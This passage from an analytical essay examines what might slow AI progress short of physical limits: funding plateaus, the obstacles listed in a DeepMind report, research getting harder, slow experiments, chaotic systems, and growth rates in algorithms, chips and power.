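His example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. A few years later it had halved, and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. No physical law stopped the landings. This weakens the argument from the tower, because most plateaus that matter in practice have causes other than physical laws. Failed predictions of a fundamental barrier are therefore weak evidence about whether money will run out.

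Carlini said he would take rapid growth more seriously if models started to improve their successors by producing training data, and developers now use synthetic data on a large scale. He doubted that investors would provide hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars without obvious benefits, and AI capital spending has since approached $1 trillion a year. Both developments favour growth so far, but the three to five years in his forecast end between 2028 and 2030.

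### Obstacles other than physical limits

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, examines what might stop AI from progressing past human level. It describes a maximum for one formal measure, which averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle represent and gives simpler tasks more weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score by considering every computable explanation of what it observes. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, so the maximum doesn't indicate how far a real system could get.

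They also list seven obstacles, each with something that might overcome it.

| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Synthetic data, simulations, learning by trial and error |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, better efficiency, more construction |
| Present kinds of neural network are not enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
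| Research gets harder | AI systems that do research |
| Models trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Many systems working together, or learning directly from the world |
| Nobody can test superhuman systems quickly and reliably | Tests built by AI, and AI help for human judges |
| Governments or developers slow down on purpose | Competition between companies and between countries |

Genewein and colleagues leave open how large each of these obstacles is. The fifth is the most speculative. They argue that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it.

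### Harder research and slow experiments

Keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to a study that Genewein and colleagues cite. But they argue that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from rising investment. If it came only from better chips (1.5-fold a year) and better algorithms (3-fold a year), it would take about 23 months.

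Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes only 70% as long, and progress speeds up. If it needs four times as much, it takes twice as long, and progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising. Software could then stall far below any physical limit. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson wrote that research might already be getting harder fast enough to slow progress, and that even if it wasn't at first, there was a good chance it would be at some point during 10 orders of magnitude of improvement.

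AI researchers also have to wait for results. Thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of an organism, unless a simulation can replace it. Suppose a battery project needs six years of analysis and design and four years of tests on ageing cells. If AI does the thinking 1,000 times as fast, the project still takes just over four years, and thinking a million times as fast would save only about two more days. Amdahl's law describes the same problem in computing. The tests could take less than four years if better analysis reduced the number needed or a laboratory ran more of them at once.

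### Systems that more computation barely helps to predict

In *chaotic* systems, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues give the weather as an example of a chaotic system that computers can't simulate precisely enough over long periods. They also list limited measurement precision among the fundamental limits on any intelligence.

As a simplified example, suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error is as large as the normal variation in the weather.

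| Error at the start, relative to normal variation | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13 days |
| 0.1% | 20 days |
| 0.01% | 27 days |

Each tenfold reduction in the starting error adds just under seven days to the forecast. Using that extra precision requires a grid ten times as fine in all three dimensions and time steps a tenth as long, which together take about 10,000 times as much computation. At that rate, Forethought's entire 23 OOMs would extend the forecast by about 38 days, and only if measurements of the atmosphere became more than 500,000 times as precise. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, where small errors grow faster than large ones.

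This limits one kind of ability but doesn't affect many others. Average temperatures over decades can be predictable even when the weather on a given day isn't, and a farmer with good irrigation needs forecasts less. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where perfect play would require an impossibly large search but programs play extremely well without it. They conclude that the fundamental limits they list seldom determine whether AI could achieve something specific, such as a cure for ageing.

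### What a distant limit means for the next decade

The estimates are more useful when compared with the speed of growth. The table uses the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for algorithms, investment and hardware, and the 2.7-year doubling time for energy efficiency. If compute grows faster than energy efficiency, the rest of the growth has to come from more power.

| Source of growth | Recent growth per year | Growth over ten years | Physical room | Years until the room runs out |
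|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 4.8 OOMs | 12 OOMs | 25 |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.3-fold | 1.1 OOMs | 6.5 OOMs | 58 |
| Power for AI | 2.9-fold | 4.6 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs on Earth | 12 |

Neither algorithms nor chips would reach their estimated limits within ten years, so there is little reason to expect physics to stop them in that time. Growth in AI's electricity use, however, will almost certainly slow within the decade. If AI now uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and its use grows 2.9-fold a year, in five and a half to six and a half years it would need as much as the whole world generates today. Cost and construction times will slow that growth long before the supply of sunlight does.

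If AI's power use levelled off at 10% of today's world electricity, effective compute would grow by about 7.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in ten years instead of 10.5. If algorithmic progress also slowed to half its pace, because researchers had less compute for experiments or because good ideas got harder to find, effective compute would grow by about 5.3 OOMs. None of these three figures depends on whether the physical limit is 16 or 35 OOMs away.
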